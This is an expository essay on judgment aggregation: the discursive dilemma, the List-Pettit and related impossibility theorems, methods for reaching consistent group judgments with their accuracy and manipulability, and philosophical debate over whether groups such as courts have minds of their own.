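The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved a famous theorem of the same kind about preferences in 1951. When a group chooses between two alternatives, majority voting has much to recommend it. A theorem that May published in 1952 singles it out as the only rule that meets a short list of attractive conditions. With three or more alternatives, majority preferences can run in a circle, as Condorcet had found. Arrow showed that other rules do no better if they meet his conditions:

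- The rule must work for every combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers x to y, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how members rank x and y.
- No single member's preferences always prevail.

No rule that satisfies these four conditions always produces a coherent group ranking. The third, which Arrow called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, corresponds to the independence condition for judgments.

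List and Pettit concluded in a companion paper of 2004 that neither their theorem nor Arrow's follows directly from the other, although the two are very similar. One could try to turn judgments into preferences by treating each complete set of findings as a candidate in an election, but a judge's findings reveal only that judge's favourite candidate, not how the judge would rank the rest.

The missing rankings can determine whether the judges' preferences have a clear winner. In the contract case, Judge 1's favourite is a valid contract without a breach, Judge 2's is a breach without a valid contract, and Judge 3's is both. If Judges 1 and 3 each rank Judge 2's favourite second, it beats every other pair of findings in a head-to-head vote. The judges' preferences then have a clear winner even though their judgments produce a discursive dilemma. List and Pettit also give an example of the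 reverse, with circular preferences and no dilemma.

Translating preferences into judgments works better, since a ranking is a set of judgments about which of two things is better. List and Pettit had proved their theorem for a logic that cannot express general rules about all alternatives, such as the requirement that a ranking never run in a circle, so they proved a separate theorem for rankings. Its conditions are stronger than Arrow's in some respects, since they include anonymity and a kind of systematicity. But they don't require the group to respect unanimous preferences, so even a voting rule that sometimes overrode everyone's wishes would fail.

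Dietrich and List later proved a theorem for a much wider class of logics, and this one does cover Arrow's framework, as Nagai and Ono recount in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026). For rankings without ties, the connection is easy to see. The propositions that rank three policies form a totally blocked, even-number-negatable agenda. Independence then amounts to Arrow's third condition, and respect for unanimity to his second. The third row of the table therefore yields a dictator, just as Arrow's theorem does. (When ties are possible, Arrow's dictator is slightly weaker, because the group has to follow the dictator's strict preferences but not the dictator's indifference.)

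### Judgments about what must be true

Groups sometimes have to judge whether something must be or may be the case, not simply whether it is. Nagai and Ono show that such judgments can be no easier for a group to combine than plain factual ones, though they might seem less tightly connected. This can happen even when the agenda contains only statements about necessity. They exclude plain factual propositions because the earlier theorems would otherwise apply immediately.

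In modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, "necessarily p" is true in a situation if p is true in every situation accessible from it. One arrangement Nagai and Ono consider has a starting point and six other situations in a ring, numbered 0 to 5. Situations 0 and 1 are accessible from the starting point, and only the next situation on the ring is accessible from each of the six.

At the starting point, "necessarily p" means that p is true in situations 0 and 1. Each extra "necessarily" shifts this one step round the ring, so "necessarily, necessarily p" means that p is true in 1 and 2, and the triple version means that p is true in 2 and 3. Anyone who accepts the single and triple statements therefore believes that p is true in situations 0 to 3, and must accept the double one. But a group that votes by majority might not. If one member accepts all three statements, another accepts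 only the single one and a third accepts only the triple one, the single and triple statements each pass by two votes to one. The double statement is rejected by the same margin.

Overlaps like this one connect all the statements around the ring. Nagai and Ono prove that a rule must be a dictatorship if it respects unanimity and treats accepting a statement the same way as accepting its negation. Without the second requirement, the group could again use the unanimous court's rule and stay consistent, accepting each necessity statement only when every member does and otherwise accepting its negation. Few committees will ever vote on whether something is necessarily necessary, so the result matters mainly for theory. It shows that the logical connections behind these theorems can arise from the way possibilities are arranged, without any "and", "or" or "if" in the propositions.

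### Possible failures and frequent failures

These theorems all concern what a rule can guarantee. A single profile at which a rule fails is enough to refute it, but the theorems don't show how often that profile will occur in real groups.

When three people vote by majority on P, Q and "P and Q", about 9% of the possible profiles give an inconsistent result, the same share as for the three ministers. With five people, 150 of 1,024 profiles do, or about 15%. If every profile is equally likely, the chance of inconsistency approaches 25% as the group grows. In a large group, P and Q each have an even chance of a majority, so both get one about a quarter of the time. But only about a quarter of the members accept both, so the majority almost always rejects "P and Q".

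But opinions in real groups are not random. Members hear the same evidence and often persuade one another, and some were appointed because they already agreed. List expects inconsistent majorities to be more likely in large, diverse electorates than in expert panels, where opinions tend to be closer together. A panel could vote by majority on connected questions for decades without contradicting itself.

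The theorems also do not rule out any procedure that breaks one of their conditions, such as voting only on the premises and deriving the conclusion from them. List and Pettit conclude that a group can secure consistent judgments only by being less responsive to its members' views or by accepting less than full rationality, for example by leaving some questions undecided.

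## How can a group reach consistent judgments, and what does each method cost?

To guarantee consistent judgments, a group must give up at least one condition of the 2002 theorem, and which one it gives up can change the outcome. In the contract case, Judge 1 finds no breach, Judge 2 finds no valid contract, and only Judge 3 finds the defendant liable. The table shows how the court would rule under five methods.

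| Method | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? | Condition given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based procedure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Systematicity |
| Conclusion-based procedure | No view | No view | No | Completeness and systematicity |
| Judge 1 decides alone | Yes | No | No | Anonymity |
| Supermajority of more than two thirds | No view | No view | No view | Completeness |
| Nearest consistent judgment set | Tie | Tie | Tie | Systematicity |

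### Voting on the reasons or on the verdict

Under the premise-based procedure, the judges vote on validity and breach, and the court derives its verdict from the results. Two of the three judges think the defendant is not liable, but they do not vote on that question. The procedure gives up the independence part of systematicity, since the verdict depends on votes about other questions. List and Pettit note that the premises must be logically independent, or the votes on them could contradict one another. If the premises do not settle everything else on the agenda, the group will have no judgment on some questions.

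Under the conclusion-based procedure, the judges vote on liability alone, and the defendant wins by two votes to one. The court then has no view on the contract or the breach. This is also a way of shrinking the agenda to one yes-or-no question, which a group can answer by majority vote without contradicting itself.

List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* connects the two procedures with rival ideals of collective decision-making. Under one ideal, a group should decide what to do and leave its members' reasons private. Legislators may all want to protect a natural habitat, although some value its wildlife, some its religious significance and some the money that tourists bring. If they declared that protecting it honours God's creation, they might offend atheists who would otherwise vote for protection. Under the other ideal, a majority decision is legitimate only if the group can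 give reasons for it that fit its other decisions.

A group that votes only on conclusions has no collective reasons to offer for them. If a court decides this way, a losing party who asks for an explanation can learn only how many judges voted each way. This is a bigger problem for a court, whose findings may bind later courts, than for a legislature creating a park.

A group can also divide the premises among specialists. List calls this the distributed premise-based procedure in *Collective Wisdom*. If the court left validity to Judge 1 and breach to Judge 2, it would hold the defendant liable, although neither of them thinks so. Such a court gives up anonymity as well as systematicity, but its findings may be better informed.

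### Authority, supermajorities and compromise

Letting one consistent person decide everything guarantees consistency. List and Pettit point out that groups can grant this power in a more limited form. The court might vote on all three questions and call on a presiding judge only if the results clash, perhaps with a right of appeal. Company directors similarly keep the company's commitments consistent, but they may face a shareholder revolt.

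In the contract case, the defendant wins if Judge 1 or Judge 2 presides and loses if Judge 3 does. The limited version of the power makes the judges unequal less often, but it violates systematicity, because whether the majority's finding on validity stands depends on how the judges voted on breach and liability.

A supermajority rule treats all members and all questions alike. Let k be the number of propositions in the largest minimally inconsistent set on the agenda. If each member is consistent and the group accepts a proposition only when more than (k − 1)/k of its members do, the group never contradicts itself. For the court, k = 3, so the threshold is more than two thirds, and fewer than a third of the members reject any accepted proposition. Any three accepted propositions therefore receive fewer rejections in total than the court has members, so at least one member accepts all three.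 Since that member is consistent, the three propositions are too. For the employees voting on a pay sacrifice, k = 4, and the threshold is more than three quarters.

A threshold of more than two thirds requires all three judges to agree, and the judges in the contract case are not unanimous on any question. A default rule, such as ruling against the plaintiff unless the court finds liability, would end the dispute but favour defendants.

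A larger group can reach the threshold on some propositions and still have no view on one that follows from them. Suppose seven of ten judges accept validity, seven accept breach and four accept both. The court would hold that there was a valid contract and a breach, but it would have no view on liability, because neither the four judges in favour nor the six against meet the threshold. List and Pettit consider having the group also accept whatever follows logically from the propositions it already accepts. The court would then find the defendant liable with the support of only four of the ten judges, so the method would no longer satisfy systematicity.

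A group might insist on accepting these logical consequences while keeping systematicity. List reports that if the group also respects unanimous opinions, its only options are *oligarchies*, in which the group accepts exactly what every member of some fixed subgroup accepts. The subgroup can be one member, who is then a dictator, or the whole group, which then needs unanimity for every judgment. Each oligarch can block any finding, so even slight disagreement among them can produce a stalemate. Bodies with a strong culture of consensus, such as the UN Security Council, may accept that risk, but a trial court hardly could.

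A group can seek a compromise by using a distance-based rule. Pigozzi introduced these rules to judgment aggregation in 2006, drawing on methods computer scientists use to merge conflicting sets of information. The distance between two judgment sets is the number of questions on which they differ, and the group adopts the consistent set with the smallest total distance from its members' sets. The court has four consistent sets to choose from.

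| Possible ruling (valid, breach, liable) | Distance from Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, no, no | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| No, yes, no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Yes, yes, yes | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| No, no, no | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The three judges' own judgment sets tie at 4 because every majority in the case is two to one, so the court needs a tie-breaker. To become consistent, the court must overturn at least one majority, and the nearest consistent set overturns the narrowest one. In a court of seven, validity might pass by five votes to two and breach by four to three, while liability fails by five to two. The court would then keep the two larger majorities and find no breach.

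This method suits a group whose members cannot agree on which questions are the premises. In a court, it would let strong opposition to the verdict reverse a finding of fact.

### When majority voting is safe

If the members' opinions follow a suitable pattern, a group can do without universal domain and use ordinary majority voting on every question. In the best-known pattern, *unidimensional alignment*, the members can stand in a line so that, on each question, everyone who says "yes" is on one side and everyone who says "no" is on the other. Here is an example with three other judges.

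| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid contract? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Breach? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Liable? | Yes | No | No | No |

The judges line up from the most to the least sympathetic to the plaintiff, with Judge B in the middle. The majority agrees with Judge B on every question, because a block of votes that starts at one end must include the middle judge to be a majority. The court is therefore consistent if Judge B is. This does not make Judge B a dictator, since a different judge may be in the middle in the next case.

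The judges in the contract case cannot line up in this way. Only Judge 2 rejects validity, only Judge 1 rejects breach, and only Judge 3 accepts liability. A judge who is alone on a proposition must stand at an end of the line, but there are three such judges and only two ends.

Majority judgments are also consistent under a looser pattern, where every minimally inconsistent set on the agenda contains two propositions that no member accepts together. Suppose every judge who finds a breach also finds the defendant liable. Then "there was a breach" and "the defendant is not liable" cannot both win a majority, because any two majorities share a member, who would have to accept both.

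Some theorists of deliberative democracy hope that discussion will bring opinions closer to such a pattern. List mentions some evidence of this effect, but it concerns preferences, not judgments, and he doubts that discussion will always be enough when people start far apart. A group that relies on alignment also needs a plan for when its members' opinions do not align.

### The order of the questions

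The premise-based procedure is an example of what List calls a *sequential priority rule*. The group takes its questions in a fixed order and votes only on those that its earlier answers haven't settled. In the contract case, majority votes on any two questions settle the third, and each pair gives a different ruling.

| The judges vote on | The court derives | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
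|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity and breach | Liability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Validity and liability | No breach | Yes | No | No |
| Breach and liability | No valid contract | No | Yes | No |

The judges hold the same opinions in every row. The plaintiff wins only if liability comes last, so whoever sets the order can choose the winner. We can't tell which order is right by counting votes, because each ruling overturns one majority of two to one. The judges won't be neutral about the order, since each ruling exactly matches one judge's opinions.

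List thinks this dependence on order can be a virtue or a vice. Some propositions do come before others, as constitutional principles come before ordinary laws. Contract law has a natural order too, because the contract and the breach are the reasons for liability. But List and Pettit warn that people often disagree about which questions are the premises. An engineer may be more confident that a bridge is safe than that any particular claim about its bolts and cables is true, and may reason from the bridge's safety to the soundness of its parts.

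When no chair sets the order of the questions, events can determine it. The political party described earlier had to cut other spending because it had already voted on taxes and defence. If it had voted on the two spending questions first, majorities would have supported more spending on each, and it would have had to raise taxes. Two parties with identical members could therefore adopt opposite tax policies if they voted on the questions in different orders. Someone who wants a particular answer can exploit this by choosing which question the group considers first.

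### Voting against one's own opinion

These results all assume that members vote sincerely, but under the premise-based procedure, Judge 1 has a reason not to. Judge 1 believes the contract was valid and the defendant is not liable. If Judge 1 votes against validity, the court will find no valid contract by two votes to one, and the defendant will win. Judge 2 can get the same verdict by voting against breach. Under the conclusion-based procedure, neither judge could gain by voting insincerely, because the only vote is on liability.

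In *Collective Wisdom*, List discusses a historical example from the political theorist Jon Elster. In 1789, France's Constituent Assembly had to choose between a parliament with one chamber and one with two. The Assembly had three factions of roughly equal size. The moderates wanted a stable regime and thought two chambers would help, so they favoured two. The radicals also wanted stability but thought two chambers would undermine it. The reactionaries agreed with the moderates about the effect of two chambers but wanted an unstable regime. The factions' opinions therefore had the same pattern as the three judges'.

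The Assembly voted only on the number of chambers, and the proposal for two lost. Sincere votes on the two premises would have favoured it. But the radicals could have blocked the proposal by pretending not to want stability, and the reactionaries by pretending to believe that two chambers would not bring it.

If every member cares only about the final decision, members do best to vote for every premise if they accept the conclusion and against every premise if they reject it. List reports a proof that when they vote this way, the premise-based procedure always gives the same verdict as the conclusion-based one.

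The court can reach the same verdict with much worse findings. In the contract case, Judges 1 and 2 would each vote "no" on both premises. The court would then announce that there was no valid contract and no breach, although a majority of its judges believe the opposite on each point. This is the only one of the four consistent rulings that no judge believes.

Members who care most about the court's findings on the premises have no reason to misreport their views on those premises. List speculates that open discussion may encourage this attitude, and suggests that members may fear for their reputations if colleagues catch them pretending. Moen (2021) is less optimistic, arguing that members vote strategically to gain control of their group and that the resulting attitudes make no sense if one treats the group as an agent.

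Theorists call a rule *manipulable* if some member, in some profile, could bring the group's judgment on a proposition into line with their own by misreporting their views. Dietrich and List proved in 2007 that a rule avoids this if and only if it satisfies independence and monotonicity. Independence means that the group's finding on breach depends only on votes about breach, so lying about the contract cannot change it. Monotonicity means that extra support never counts against a proposition, so a judge who believes there was a breach cannot help that finding by voting against it. The most promising methods give up independence, so they allow strategic voting.

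The unanimity test from the previous section is one rule that resists manipulation. It turns every split vote into a "no", so a judge who disagrees with a "no" cannot reverse it alone. No judge can disagree with a "yes", because it requires every judge to vote for it.

*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) extends these results from yes-or-no questions to numerical estimates. In one example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its gross domestic product (GDP), which is the product of the first two.

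| | Output per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | 3,016 billion |

Each expert's figures are consistent, but neither the medians nor the averages are. Multiplying the median output per worker by the median number of workers gives a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, while the median estimate of GDP is 2,900 billion. The same calculation with averages gives 3,090 billion, while the average estimate of GDP is 3,016 billion.

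Averages are also easy to manipulate. Expert 2, who thinks there are 39 million workers, can raise the average above 30 million by reporting 60 million instead. The median would stay at 26 million if Expert 2 reported any figure above that.

Dietrich and List prove that when a problem links three or more variables in this way, no rule can resist manipulation, guarantee consistent results and also meet three further conditions. The rule must accept every profile of consistent estimates, and it must treat all members equally. Finally, if the group splits into two camps, each with its own complete set of estimates, and one camp prevails, that camp must still prevail when the two swap estimates. The unanimity test fails this last condition, because one judge who says "no" to everything prevails over two who say "yes" to everything, but would lose if they swapped answers.

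The panel could restore consistency by taking the median estimates of output per worker and the number of workers, then multiplying them. Nobody could then manipulate the panel's estimate of either premise, but someone could still manipulate its estimate of GDP. Expert 1 expects GDP to be 2,900 billion euros, whereas the panel's figure would be 2,756 billion. By reporting about 27.4 million workers instead of 25 million, Expert 1 would become the median on that question and bring the panel's GDP figure to roughly 2,900 billion. To do this, Expert 1 would need to know roughly what the others estimated. Dietrich and List stress that people may also choose not to manipulate the result because they care about telling the truth.

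### How often each method gets the right answer

Many group decisions concern questions of fact, so it also matters how often a method leads to the right answer. Suppose three members judge two premises, and the conclusion is true if and only if both premises are true. Each member has a 70% chance of being right about each premise, and all these judgments are independent.

A majority is right about a premise if all three members are right or exactly two are, which has a probability of 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. If both premises are true, the premise-based procedure gives the right verdict when both majorities are right, which has a probability of 0.784² ≈ 0.61.

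Under the conclusion-based procedure, a member votes for the conclusion only if they accept both premises. When both premises are true, each member accepts both with probability 0.7² = 0.49, and at least two of the three members do so with probability 0.49³ + 3 × 0.49² × 0.51 ≈ 0.49. The group therefore rejects a true conclusion slightly more than half the time.

If both premises are false, each member has a 30% chance of wrongly accepting each one. A majority wrongly accepts a given premise with probability 1 − 0.784 = 0.216. The premise-based procedure leads to a false approval only if a majority wrongly accepts each premise, which has probability 0.216² ≈ 0.047, so the verdict is right about 95% of the time. Under the conclusion-based procedure, each member wrongly accepts both premises with probability 0.09. At least two members do so with probability 0.09³ + 3 × 0.09² × 0.91 ≈ 0.023,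 so the verdict is right about 98% of the time. The same method gives the figures for one true premise and one false one.

| Premises | Premise-based verdict is right | Conclusion-based verdict is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | 61% | 49% |
| One true, one false | 83% | 89% |
| Both false | 95% | 98% |

When both premises are false, the premise-based procedure produces about twice as many false approvals as the conclusion-based procedure, 4.7% against 2.3%. When only one premise is false, both rates rise, to about 17% and 11%.

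These differences all come from profiles with a discursive dilemma. If two members accept the conclusion, they both accept both premises, so the premise-based procedure also approves the conclusion. But it approves the conclusion too when each premise has a majority and the conclusion does not. This happens about 13% of the time when both premises are true, and the extra approvals are then correct. It happens about 6% of the time when one premise is false and 2% when both are, and the extra approvals are then mistakes.

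If each premise is as likely to be true as false, the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures both give the right verdict about 81% of the time. A group this small should therefore choose mainly by which mistake is worse. In List's example, a committee grants a lecturer tenure only for excellence in both teaching and research. A university worried about its reputation would prefer the conclusion-based procedure, and a deserving candidate would prefer the premise-based one.

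The opposite holds when a single reason is enough, as in Kornhauser and Sager's example of a convicted defendant who appeals on two grounds. Voting on each ground separately then makes the court less likely to allow the appeal, so it mistakenly reverses fewer convictions and mistakenly upholds more.

A group may also want to be right about its reasons. Under the premise-based procedure, the three-member group gets both premises right about 61% of the time, whether the premises are true or false. Many of the correct rejections in the table therefore rest on at least one mistaken finding. The conclusion-based procedure gives the group no findings on the premises.

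The premise-based procedure looks much better in larger groups. Suppose both premises are true and each member has a 60% chance of being right about each one. Each member then has only a 36% chance of accepting both. As the group grows, a majority becomes almost certain to accept each premise and almost certain to reject the conclusion. The group then faces the discursive dilemma, and the premise-based verdict is correct. The same happens for any individual accuracy between 50% and about 71% (the square root of one half). At 70%, the group has to be much larger, because each member's chance of accepting both premises is 49%, which is close to half.

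List also describes cases that favour the conclusion-based procedure. In one, a space agency's experts must judge whether a shuttle is safe, which requires all three of its components to work. Suppose one component is faulty. Each expert has a 60% chance of noticing something is wrong but only a 20% chance of blaming any particular component. In a large panel, a majority will say the shuttle is unsafe, but a majority will also approve each component. If the panel derives its verdict from votes on the components, it will declare the shuttle safe.

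The calculations for large groups also depend on members making independent mistakes. Dietrich and List consider that assumption unrealistic, because members talk to one another and rely on the same evidence. A skilful forgery that makes an invalid contract look valid may deceive a court of thirty as easily as a court of three. They prove that larger groups can still be more reliable when such misleading situations are possible but less common than helpful ones, though reliability usually levels off short of certainty. Their theorem concerns median estimates of numerical variables and covers majority votes on yes-or-no questions as a special case.

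### Returning to the question

A group can also wait to see whether a contradiction arises before deciding how to resolve it. Pettit describes a procedure in which members vote on every question and treat the results as provisional. The results stand if they are consistent. If not, the members decide whether to change the conclusion or a premise.

In the contract case, the judges would learn that majorities have provisionally found a valid contract, a breach and no liability. This is useful to know because at least one of those majorities must be wrong. Under the premise-based procedure, the judges might never discover the inconsistency, since they would not vote on liability.

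Deciding what to revise may be difficult. Each judge has lost exactly one vote: Judge 1 on breach, Judge 2 on validity and Judge 3 on liability. If each asks the court to reverse that vote, the court faces another three-way tie. Discussion can break the tie by changing someone's mind. Suppose Judge 1 persuades Judge 3 that the evidence of a breach is weak. Both then agree that there was a valid contract but no breach and no liability, and the court has a consistent majority for its ruling. If nobody changes their mind, the judges need some other way to choose, such as Kornhauser and Sager's metavote on which method to use.

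The feedback procedure gives up independence, since the final answer to one question can depend on the answers to the others. It is also less predictable than the other methods, because the same initial votes can lead to different rulings after different discussions. This means it is not strictly an aggregation rule of the kind the theorems describe. Members can still act strategically by pressing for revisions that produce the verdict they want. In *Collectivizing Public Reason*, Moen nevertheless defends a deliberative procedure for groups that must give reasons for their decisions, arguing that it gives members an incentive to share information and leads to the outcomes they find most acceptable.

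Feedback is especially useful when a group makes its decisions months apart. In September, the political party could reconsider its promise on taxes instead of letting its two earlier votes dictate the third. But voters and allies may have relied on that promise, and they will trust the party less if it treats every past decision as provisional.

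## Can a group's judgments be read off from its members' views?

If a reporter asked the three judges in the contract case whether the defendant is liable, two would answer no and one would answer yes. Under the premise-based procedure, the court would find the defendant liable all the same. List and Pettit think that gaps of this kind tell us something about what groups are. Their argument has four steps:

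1. A group that acts over time must keep its judgments consistent, and it must reach a judgment on every question that its plans depend on.
2. When those questions are connected, a group cannot in general do this by settling each question on the basis of its members' views on that question alone.
3. The group's judgment on a question therefore depends on its members' judgments on many questions, and on the procedure that combines them.
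4. What the group thinks is therefore not readily reducible to what its members think, and talk about the group's attitudes is not a redundant way of talking about theirs.

Pettit's example of a political party that had to balance its budget illustrates the first step, and the impossibility theorems support the second. Critics have mostly attacked the last step.

### How one judge's second thoughts can reverse a verdict

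Suppose the contract required the defendant to deliver goods by a certain date. The judges vote on the contract and the breach, and the court derives its verdict from those votes.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Court | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Before the court rules, Judge 2 rechecks the delivery records and concludes that the goods arrived on time. Judge 2 still thinks that the contract was invalid and that the defendant owes nothing.

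| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | No | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Court | Yes | No | No |

Each judge has the same opinion about liability in both tables, but the court reaches opposite verdicts.

Philosophers describe this kind of case in terms of supervenience, a relation of dependence in which one set of facts cannot differ unless another set does. A group's judgments have what List calls *propositionwise supervenience* if its judgment on any proposition p cannot differ unless some member's judgment on p differs. In the notation of the theorems, for any two profiles:

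If p ∈ Jᵢ ⇔ p ∈ J′ᵢ for every member i, then p ∈ F(J₁, …, Jₙ) ⇔ p ∈ F(J′₁, …, J′ₙ).

This is the same as the independence condition, and the two tables show that the premise-based procedure violates it. *Setwise supervenience* is weaker. The group's judgment on p may change when a member changes their mind about anything on the agenda, but it must stay the same if every member's whole judgment set does. Every aggregation rule satisfies this condition, because a rule assigns exactly one result to each profile.

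Votes on the conclusion are still good evidence of what the court will decide. The court always finds the defendant liable if at least two judges do, and never if none does, so the votes fail to settle the verdict only when exactly one judge votes for liability. That happens in 27 of the 64 possible profiles, and the court finds the defendant liable in six of those 27.

What an outsider needs to know depends on the group's method.

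| How the court decides | What settles its judgment on liability |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on every question | The judges' views on liability |
| Supermajority on every question | The judges' views on liability |
| One judge decides alone | That judge's view on liability |
| Premise-based procedure | The judges' views on the contract and the breach |
| Nearest consistent judgment set | The judges' views on all three questions, and any tie-breaker |
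| Provisional votes, then discussion | The judges' views on all three questions, and how the discussion goes |

Under the first three methods, outsiders can read off the court's judgments one question at a time, but the court risks contradictions, gaps or rule by one judge. List and Pettit's second step therefore needs the words "in general", because it doesn't apply to a firm with a single owner or a committee that accepts having no view whenever its members are divided.

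Even the members' complete judgment sets may not determine a group's judgments when the group builds on its earlier decisions. The order in which the political party voted could decide its tax policy, and a court may have to follow precedents set by judges who died long ago. Such a group's judgments then depend partly on its record and on the views of people who no longer belong to it. Setwise supervenience can be extended to cover these cases, since the record is itself a product of what individuals once thought and did.

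### Realism without a separate mind

List and Pettit call their position non-redundant realism. They contrast it with a view they find in Thomas Hobbes, on which many people become one agent by authorising a person or small body to speak and act for them all. On this view, such a group is a real agent that can make plans and keep promises. But mentioning it is redundant, because one could replace any sentence about what the group thinks with one about what its spokesman thinks, without losing information.

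A court that uses the premise-based procedure has no such spokesman. Nobody could replace "the court holds the defendant liable" with "such and such judges hold the defendant liable", because in the contract case only Judge 3 does. An accurate replacement would have to describe the votes on the contract and the breach, and the rule that links them to the verdict, and it would fit only this case. Sixteen of the 64 possible profiles lead the court to find a valid contract, a breach and liability. A plaintiff who wants to collect damages needs to know that the court ruled this way, but doesn't need to know which of the sixteen profiles led to the ruling.

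List and Pettit hold that a group's capacity for agency supervenes on its members' contributions, meaning that it cannot change unless something about the members changes. They see nothing mysterious in this and do not believe in an extra mental substance. Most of their opponents agree. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency*, which tests the idea on court decisions, notes that hardly anyone now defends group agents that exist independently of individuals. The dispute is about groups whose attitudes depend on those of individuals but cannot readily be derived from them.

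### Does complicated dependence show anything?

Sylvan (2012), in *How to Be a Redundant Realist*, argues that List and Pettit's conclusion does not follow from their premises, partly because "depends on" is ambiguous. A wage depends on the negotiations that led to it, but it does not consist of negotiations. Similarly, the votes on the contract and the breach might explain how the court came to hold the defendant liable without being what the court's view consists in. If so, that those votes were on other propositions does not bear on whether the court's view reduces to the judges' attitudes.

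Sylvan suggests that a group's belief in a proposition may depend in a simple way on its members' attitudes to that same proposition, as long as we look for attitudes weaker than personal belief. Suppose that after the count all three judges accept, for the purposes of the court's work, that the defendant is liable. Two of them privately disagree, but they sign the order and will treat the matter as closed in later hearings. The court's view then matches an attitude that every judge holds. Sylvan points out that such theories, including Gilbert's early proposal about joint acceptance, are popular among philosophers of joint belief, and that List and Pettit never discuss them.

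This is a good objection to inferring that a group's judgment does not reduce to what its members think just because few of them believe it. But members may not always hold the weaker attitude.

Suppose the court's registrar works out the verdict from the ballots while the judges are away. The court's position seems settled before any judge has accepted it. Sylvan's defender could say that the judges accepted in advance whatever the ballots implied, but that is an attitude toward a procedure, not toward the defendant's liability.

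List and Pettit also suggest that groups depend on their members so holistically that one cannot predict facts about the group from facts about the members. Sylvan replies that this is either false or uncontroversial. Suppose nine judges each vote on ten premises. Anyone with those ninety votes and the court's rule could work out the ruling in a few minutes, so the claim is false if "facts about the members" includes all of this. If the phrase covers only the judges' opinions on the final question, the claim is uncontroversial, because the contract case shows that such opinions don't always predict the verdict.

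Setwise supervenience guarantees that the votes and the rule fix the result, so the result can in principle be calculated from them. List and Pettit claim only that group attitudes are not *readily* reducible, which is a claim about how much an outsider would have to find out, not about what exists. Read this way, the claim survives, but it supports less than the word "realism" might suggest. A football team's position in the league can't be read off from its own matches, because it also depends on every other team's results. Yet the league table is nothing more than the match results and the points system, and it isn't an agent. If a court is an agent, that must be because of what its judgments do, not because they depend on its members' views in a complicated way.

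### Intentions to follow a procedure

*Do corporations have minds of their own?* (Ludwig 2017) offers a deflationary account of corporations, the groups that seem to have the strongest claim to minds of their own. A corporation can keep the same goals and policies through generations of staff, which tempts people to attribute those goals to the corporation itself. Ludwig starts from the roles that people occupy. A treasurer, like a banknote, has a function only because people collectively accept it. Unlike a banknote, a treasurer performs that function partly by acting intentionally in the role, and Ludwig calls this kind of function a status role.

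On this approach, a group decision rests on conditional intentions. Each judge intends to go along with whatever the court's procedure yields, provided the others do the same. Before the vote, no judge intends to order the defendant to pay. Once the procedure yields a finding of liability, each judge's general intention leads to a particular intention to help issue the order. Clerks and bailiffs have similar intentions for their own roles. Votes, a rule and the intentions of individuals are enough to explain the decision, without a further mind that intends the payment.

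List and Pettit can accept nearly all of this. In earlier work with David Schweikard, Pettit described group agents as something members establish through joint action, each with intentions about what they will do together. But the conditional intentions leave out the verdict. A judge who intends to "go along with whatever the procedure yields" has the same intention whether the plaintiff or the defendant wins, so predicting what the judges will do next also requires knowing what the procedure yielded, which is the court's judgment. Ludwig could answer that this is only a fact about ballots and a rule, and that seems right. His account removes a reason for believing in anything besides the members, their attitudes, their rules and their records, though people would still need to ask what the court decided.

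### Roth on what makes group minds indispensable

A group's consistent attitudes do not prove that it has a mind. List gives the example of a betting market. Suppose a bet that a candidate will win costs 60 cents, a bet that the candidate will not win costs 30 cents, and the correct bet pays a dollar. A trader who buys both for 90 cents is sure to make 10 cents. Traders who exploit such gaps push the two prices towards a total of one dollar, so the market's "beliefs" become coherent. But this coherence is a by-product of individuals pursuing profit, and List does not count the market as an agent.

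Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, generalizes the same worry. If individuals' attitudes fully account for a group's consistency, treating the group as a further subject seems to count the same minds twice. Roth reads the discursive dilemma as Pettit's answer, because it shows a sharp break between what the group thinks and what its members think. The argument still needs a reason to regard group minds as indispensable, and Roth distinguishes two such reasons.

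One reason to believe in group minds would be that the best theory of firms or parties perhaps needs them, just as scientists believe in some things they cannot see because their best theories need them. Roth finds this weak because social science has nothing as secure as well-established physics and has plenty of rival theories that mention only individuals. List and Pettit say that treating something as an agent helps people to predict it and to intervene. But Roth observes that, where one might expect them to cite research on firms, they appeal to practice, noting that people who think of a firm as an agent can resent it, protest against it or threaten it.

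The other, practical reason is that members of a party or a workplace who want to achieve something together find that they must keep the group's decisions consistent. If it is the group that finds this, the argument assumes what it is meant to prove. If it is each member, then keeping the group consistent has to make sense from that member's point of view, and the dilemma makes this difficult.

Roth imagines three colleagues travelling from the airport to a convention in Chicago. They will take the train if and only if it is safe enough, quick enough and scenic enough. Their opinions follow the same pattern as the employees' opinions about the pay sacrifice, so the group boards a train that none of them thinks it should take. If one of them boards against her own judgment for no reason, she is irrational, and her point of view can't show that group consistency is a practical necessity. If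 she boards because she intends to do what the group decides, her behaviour makes sense, but then individual intentions explain why all three are on the train. The gap between the group and its members, which was supposed to reveal a separate mind, is then smaller than it seemed.

Roth grants that the two levels still differ in content, because an intention to do as the group decides is not about trains. That difference is enough to support List and Pettit's claim that outsiders cannot read the group's decision off the members' opinions of the train, but it is much less than they need to show that the group has a mind.

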